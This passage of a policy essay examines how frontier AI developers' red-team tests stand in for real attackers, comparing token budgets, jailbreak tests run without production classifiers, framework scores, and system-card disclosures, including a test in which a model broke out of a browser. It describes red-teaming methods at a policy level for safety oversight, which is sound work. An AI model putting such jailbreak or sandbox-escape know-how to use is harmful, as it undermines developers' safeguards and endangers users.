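An expiry date is useful only if the testers' margin over attackers lasts until then. In the earlier example, better public methods doubled the value of attackers' computation every four months. At that rate, testers need about 1.7 times the attackers' computation for a result to hold for three months, and about 2.8 times for six. Anthropic sets the interval between Risk Reports but not the margin, so a report could be out of date before the next one appears.

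Google DeepMind links the two more explicitly. It sets "alert thresholds" a little below its danger levels, to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. The design is sensible, but the wording leaves that decision to the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement overall but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

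According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, EU rules require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

OpenAI has also acted on doubt in practice. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra had. A rule that treats a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise partly compensates for a weak stand-in, because an inconclusive test doesn't count as a pass. But the rule doesn't help when a weak stand-in fails and the developer mistakes that failure for proof of safety.

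### Drawing out everything

Instead of naming an attacker, a rule could require testers to find everything a model can do. Testers who succeeded would know what any attacker could get out of the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a similar aim, that evaluations should not underestimate a model's full capabilities, among the features that company policies share.

However, testers can't tell when they have fully elicited a model's capabilities. AISI's results kept improving as its token budget grew, so an evaluator has to choose where to stop. The only good reason to stop at 50 million tokens rather than 500 million is a belief about how many tokens attackers will use. Full elicitation therefore requires an assumption about the threat actor, even if the policy doesn't mention one.

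One of Anthropic's plans includes a standard that outsiders could check. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The company could compare the two groups' results on the same model. Beating the whole group is also the right kind of target. But bounty hunters are stand-ins too, and the most capable criminals may prefer to keep a jailbreak rather than sell it.

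Anthropic's most demanding standard for attackers is part of a set of recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. The standard calls for a strong argument that the model will not make any users, even ones backed by leading states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, notes that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

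### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria to compare twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

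One criterion is whether a company has shown that its evaluations match the elicitation efforts of potential threat actors. Microsoft scored 75% on this criterion because of its rule on testers' resources, so such a rule is feasible for a large developer.

The study also found that every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Without a stated limit, nobody can say how low the stand-in's chance of success has to be. Most companies scored close to zero for looking for risks they had not already identified, so their tests could miss an attacker they had not considered. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might have questioned the choice of stand-in.

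These scores involve subjective judgment and measure companies' written policies rather than their practices, so a company with excellent testers but a vague policy would score badly. The study also predates the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks, so its scores for those companies may no longer apply.

California's law may encourage developers to make vague commitments. According to SaferAI, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" effort than a promise to match a gang's 26 weeks of work.

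### What system cards disclose

OpenAI's 2026 system cards describe stand-ins in much more detail than its framework requires. The table covers five tests described in the cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Who played the attacker | Time or budget | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, biology | SecureBio's specialists | About a week | Two early versions | Not the final model |
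| GPT-5.5, simulated network | The model, run by AISI | 100 million tokens per attempt | A simulated company network | Results still improving at the cap |
| Sol, browsers and other software | The model | Days | Source code and a large amount of computation | Model worked alone |
| Astra, browser | The model, with up to 64 subagents | 29 hours, then 12 more | The web | Experts could not offer ideas |
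| Astra, jailbreaks | Other AI models | A set number of attempts | Astra without its production safeguards | No stated link to a real attacker |

None of the hacking tests had skilled operators choosing targets and correcting the model's mistakes, so the tests fit OpenAI's definition of Critical better than they fit the framework's broader aim of matching attackers.

The jailbreak tests are closer to a bounding adversary in one respect, because OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that protect the released product. The attacking models therefore faced fewer obstacles than a customer would. For one set of tests, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it resists every attempt within the attacker's budget. This is a demanding measure, but in the section on jailbreaks OpenAI doesn't say whether 100 attempts would represent a casual attacker's full effort or only the start of a criminal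 group's.

OpenAI also drew half the prompts in each fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacking model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. Otherwise, a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned one attacker's habits.

Comparisons between models need more caution. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. According to the system card, the attacking models wrote the fixed sets of prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. If the 59% comes from prompts of this kind, part of Astra's lead may be due to attacks better suited to its predecessors.

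How much a reader learns also depends on which document they read. In the text of its September 1 announcement, OpenAI described expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a browser and took full control of an operating system, but it didn't give the duration, token budget or testers' names. It said that the benchmark results came from a level of access meant for defensive security work, not from the default product. Two days later, the system card gave the duration as 29 hours. The duration matters because far more people could carry out an attack that takes a little over a day than one that takes six months.

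### The case for loose wording

The companies have good reasons not to write exact numbers into their frameworks. The threat can change faster than the policy. Tests run with a token budget that was generous in 2024 would have missed most of what AISI found in 2026. People may also do only enough to meet a fixed specification, as at the nuclear plant where guards left their posts after accounting for the expected number of attackers. A developer required to defend against a gang that had $50,000 to spend might stop looking for weaknesses once it had done so.

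Publishing details could also help attackers. If a company disclosed that its red team had spent only an afternoon on a certain kind of jailbreak, criminals would know to try that kind. Anthropic allows itself to redact its Risk Reports for public safety, and the nuclear regulator keeps most of the design basis threat secret.

Matching an attacker's time would delay releases. A gang can work on one target for half a year, but Astra came out eight weeks after Sol. A developer that tested each model for as long as a gang might attack would finish after the model was obsolete. OpenAI already held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and eWeek reports that the new monitoring needs about 20% more computation for the work it covers.

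These arguments support flexible numbers, but they don't justify withholding the numbers a developer used. The strength of the evidence from ten failed attack campaigns depends on how the testers compare with real attackers. Readers who don't know who the testers were can't make that comparison, so they can't tell an excellent test from a poor one.

A regulator could instead require developers to answer a fixed list of questions and let the answers change. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) suggest asking how many malicious users there are, what they want, how much computation they have, what access they have to the model, and whether they can keep probing it. They also argue that tests should limit the number of queries for attackers with ordinary access, because the developer can ban them, and allow fine-tuning for attackers who have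 the weights. Developers would answer these questions once for the real attacker and once for the stand-in, and explain any differences.

Updating the answers doesn't have to be hard. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three separate days in the card's first month. One revision added a warning that the absence of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

Laboratories can protect secret answers by limiting who sees them, so secrecy doesn't justify leaving them unwritten. Anthropic already plans to show outside reviewers its Risk Reports with almost nothing removed. But it requires such a review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. It also commissions a check of its compliance about once a year, but this covers procedures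 rather than outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without asking whether the stand-in was strong enough.

The list would add little delay, because it wouldn't require a longer test. The testers already know how long they worked, what they could use and what they were not allowed to try.
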